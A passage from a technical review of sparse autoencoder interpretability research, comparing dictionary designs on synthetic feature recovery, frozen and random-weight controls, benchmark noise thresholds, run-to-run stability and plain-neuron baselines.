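When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent, whereas TopK recovered 99.9% of the true directions. When some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them belonging to the most common features.

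Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of active features per token allows fewer alternative solutions. But Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, found that TopK can also do worse than the standard design. Each of their activations had 768 dimensions and about 60 active features, and all features were equally common. The table gives the average cosine similarity between true and learned directions.

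| True directions | Standard (ReLU) | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| about 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| about 6,000 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| about 9,000 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| about 12,000 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Recovery therefore depends heavily on how crowded the space is, and nobody knows which setting is closest to a language model. Korznikov and colleagues' data were unusually crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 13 here.

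The ranking of designs also depends on how researchers measure recovery and train the dictionaries. On data from *SynthSAEBench*, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst of the four designs, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best among the designs they tested. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over all the true features, including the many that a dictionary has no room for, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged over the latents.

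### Freezing half of the dictionary

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three controls:

- **Frozen decoder:** The dictionary directions keep their random starting values. Training still adjusts the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The encoder trains freely.
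- **Frozen encoder:** Each latent reads the activation along a random direction. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The table gives results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. Causal editing is the RAVEL test, in which researchers try to change one fact without changing others.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
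|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one scored 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures in different places). The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

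Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match fully trained dictionaries, citing scores of 0.87 for the controls against 0.90 for the trained dictionaries on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the control scores are the best results from different controls. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but only 0.66 on probing.

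The scores also make the gap between fully trained dictionaries and the controls look smaller than it is, because the tests' baselines are well above zero. If SAEBench's baseline of 0.65 for one-latent probing applies here, full training adds 0.07, a frozen decoder adds 0.04 and the other two controls add almost nothing. On causal editing, an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave all the other facts alone. At layer 19, fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51, so the test could hardly distinguish them from the controls.

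Across both models and three layers, with three runs each, fully trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries were significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training clearly helps, but often by no more than the difference between designs. Soft-frozen BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries explained as much variance as a fully trained ReLU dictionary, so a design can beat ReLU on reconstruction without finding better directions.

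### What the controls could still learn

A soft-frozen direction can still learn a good deal. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with a given feature. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can move to 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times the feature's direction. This satisfies the limit and gives the latent a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature.

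Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly, though a similarity of 0.6 may still be enough for some edits. When they tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most about 0.31 in the same example, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Partial learning of this kind may therefore not fully explain the result.

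The other two tests, probing and automated interpretability, depend more on the encoder because they use only the latents' activations. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder of a Gemma Scope dictionary, so that each latent had another latent's direction. Scores on these two tests hardly changed, but the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Freezing the decoder can therefore lower probing and automated interpretability scores only indirectly, by changing what the encoder learns.

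Chanin also tested a dictionary with entirely random weights and a threshold set to give the usual L0. It did clearly worse than the trained dictionary on all six tests in the audit. The five-latent probing score fell from 0.86 to 0.74, and the automated interpretability score fell from 0.79 to 0.69, which is no better than a judge would score by always answering "inactive".

Sparse control, which means changing a fact by exchanging a few latents, also separates trained from frozen dictionaries because it requires both a good encoder and good directions. Makelov and colleagues found that dictionaries with frozen decoders did much worse on this test than dictionaries fully trained on the same sentence pattern. The frozen ones did about as well as dictionaries trained on general text, so training on the right data mattered about as much here as training the decoder.

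### Dictionaries for untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fully trained TopK dictionaries on activations from Pythia models with random weights. A model with random weights has learned nothing from text that a latent could represent.

In some versions, Heap and colleagues kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. In others, they randomised these too. As a further control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the activations contained no consistent information about the text.

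On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, dictionaries for the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than those for the trained ones.

Random models can produce readable latents because they still pass on information about the current token. If "file" always enters the model as the same vector, random layers turn it into other vectors that remain partly recognisable. A dictionary can then learn a latent that activates only on "file", which a language model can easily describe.

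Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In randomised models, most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained models, latents in later layers were less tied to particular tokens. The fuzzing score did not capture this difference between the dictionaries.

Replies in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* mostly blamed the score. One commenter noted that all three latents sampled from a random model in the paper's appendix were single-token latents, and that Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023. They had also found single-token latents, such as ones for "span" and "nature", along with others that activated on seemingly arbitrary pieces of LaTeX or code. They could make little sense of these others and concluded that training gives a model's activations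 a richer structure than the text alone does.

Heap and colleagues agree that dictionaries may capture more from trained models than from random ones, but argue that a high average score does not prove it. The chess study separated the trained model from a random one much more clearly, but it scored latents against known properties of the board instead of written descriptions.

The main experiments used only TopK, so they don't rank the designs. But they show how a ranking could mislead, since a design could raise its average score just by learning more single-token latents. Designs may well differ in how many they learn, as autoencoders and transcoders did in Dunefsky and colleagues' ratings.

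### How large does a difference have to be?

Even a valid test can give a different score each time, because it samples texts, latents and training examples at random. To measure this noise, Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds. If the five scores have a standard deviation s, and two dictionaries are each scored once, the difference between them must exceed about

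2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

to be reliable at the 95% level. The factor of √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for estimating s from only five scores. For automated interpretability, s was 0.004, so the difference has to exceed 0.016.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, main score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
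| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing, has 113 tasks. On TPP, a difference between two dictionaries is reliable only if one scores almost twice as high as the other.

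These thresholds account only for noise from repeated scoring. Retraining a dictionary adds more noise, so Chanin trained four slightly different versions of Matryoshka three times each. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the versions with any confidence: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL's main score. On several others, including one-latent sparse probing, a different version scored best with each of the three training seeds.

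Some scores also moved in the wrong direction. When Chanin removed 500 latents, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on. On the synthetic data, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below some trained ones. Its correlation with how well dictionaries actually recovered the features was 0.65 with 10 latents removed and −0.64 with 500. With 10 removed, TPP tracked actual recovery better for features the dictionary had no room for than for those it could represent.

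Reconstruction, sae-probes and RAVEL's main score did best in Chanin's audit, which did not examine absorption or unlearning. Probing ignores the decoder, so of these three only reconstruction and RAVEL can detect wrong decoder directions. RAVEL covers a small set of facts about entities such as cities, and in SAEBench it works only for Gemma-2-2B.

### Applying the thresholds to published gaps

Many published differences are too small to be meaningful. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, the automated interpretability scores of C2R, BatchTopK, OrtSAE and Matryoshka differed by at most 0.012, below the 0.016 threshold. Only TopK scored clearly lower. Jin and colleagues used a different judge and settings from Chanin's, so the threshold is only a guide, but their repeated training runs support the same conclusion.

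The same caution applies to the frozen dictionaries, because Korznikov and colleagues scored only 200 latents in each, once. In Chanin's tests with 200 latents, s was about 0.01, which gives a threshold of roughly 0.04. The gap between 0.90 and 0.87 is below that threshold, so it could be noise, but the true gap could also be twice as large. We can't tell from a single comparison of this size whether training helps.

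Matryoshka scores 30% to 40% higher than the other designs on SCR. That difference is large enough to be reliable, since it would be at least 0.09 if the others scored 0.3. But it is poor evidence that Matryoshka is the better design, because even a perfect dictionary can lose points on SCR.

The evidence on absorption is stronger. Matryoshka's average absorption rate was about a fifth of BatchTopK's in Jin and colleagues' repeated runs, and Bussmann and colleagues found a larger gap. Relative to the noise, this is the largest advantage over BatchTopK in these comparisons.

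### Do two training runs find the same latents?

If a dictionary's directions reflect the language model, retraining the dictionary from a different random start should produce many of the same directions. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the latents were shared between runs.

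Agreement was lower in wider dictionaries and when more latents were active, and higher after longer training. Agreement was also higher for standard and gated dictionaries than for TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement, but they used smaller ReLU dictionaries.

The L1 penalty may help because it distinguishes between codes that reconstruct an activation equally well. Suppose part of an activation has length 10. One latent pointing in the same direction can reproduce it with an activation of 10, and two latents at 45 degrees on either side can reproduce it with activations of 7.1 each. A limit on the number of active latents allows both codes if it leaves room for a second latent, but an L1 penalty favours the first because its activations sum to 10 rather than 14.2.

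*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar advantage for the standard design among the 50 most important latents. With an L1 penalty, 95% to 100% of these latents reappeared in every model when training used another seed. With TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the top 50 were 7 to 53 percentage points less reproducible than the rest of the dictionary in models where one direction accounts for at least 93% of the variance. Neither Gemma model showed this drop with any design.

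Gated dictionaries are unstable because their penalty doesn't apply to the magnitudes, which is also how they avoid shrinkage. On GPT-2, only 11% of the top 50 latents reappeared in another training run. Adding a penalty on the magnitudes raised this to 98% and slightly improved reconstruction, although L0 rose from 57 to 60. With a weaker magnitude penalty, 89% reappeared when its gradient reached only the parameters specific to the magnitude path, but just 10% when it reached only the shared encoder. A little shrinkage may therefore be worth accepting for someone who needs the same latents from one training run to the next.

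Two dictionaries can get almost the same benchmark scores while having few latents in common. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million. Loss recovered and probing scores were often close to the full-data results with only 5 million tokens, and automated interpretability scores were sometimes higher with less data. But for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a latent in the full-data dictionary, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens.

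The latents that change between runs may matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared five designs. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, it found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they lie in groups of directions that span the same space in each run. The dictionary would then find the right space but divide it differently each time. This does not fit the models in which the most important latents were the least stable, so it may not hold where one direction dominates the activations.

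Choi and colleagues tested whether stability between runs is a sign of correctness. Across their synthetic settings, agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the true directions (0.90) and of the true latent activations (0.99). Stability is therefore a useful check when the right answer is unknown, but it isn't proof. If a dictionary is too narrow, for example, every run may learn the same "mammal" latent with some of "pig" mixed in.

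Their own method replaces the encoder with a search for each activation's best sparse code, both during and after training. It then re-estimates the sizes of the chosen latents without the L1 penalty and discourages similar directions among latents that are active together. It recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings. On two vision models and two language models, agreement between runs was 17.6% higher for directions and 35.9% higher for activations than the average for six existing designs, including ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

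The search helps only if the dictionary is good. When Choi and colleagues applied it to trained ReLU dictionaries in the easiest setting, the correlation between the estimated and true activations rose from 0.83 to 0.98. For TopK dictionaries with about 9,000 latents, which had learned mostly wrong directions, the correlation stayed at 0.05.

### Plain neurons

A model's own neurons are a natural baseline because they require no dictionary training. If neurons are as easy to interpret as latents, the dictionary contributes little to a high score.

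Cammarata argued for neurons partly by revisiting InceptionV1, an image model with a well-known neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a model of the same size, trained on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture. Cammarata therefore attributes the earlier confusion to the architecture and weak tools instead of superposition. For language models, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe neurons and tested the descriptions in several ways, including detection and simulation. They also compared neurons with random directions, much as Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with random ones.

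Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active in two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely, but its automated description did not mention "John". Tests based only on activating texts may therefore underrate neurons, and comparisons that rely on such tests may favour dictionaries.

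Neurons also work fairly well in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text and steer models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods.

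Direct comparisons of neurons with dictionary latents have had mixed results. Arora and colleagues found that neurons matched autoencoder latents for sparsity. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder latents picked out phrases better than neurons did, but that the latents that matched the MLP's computation were mostly near copies of neurons. So a dictionary may add readable latents without adding much to an explanation of how the MLP works.

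The residual stream has no neurons to serve as a baseline. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition is also most likely there, because the residual stream has the greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, transcoders and MLP dictionaries should have to outscore plain neurons, while dictionaries for the residual stream, including those in SAEBench, still need frozen or random controls.
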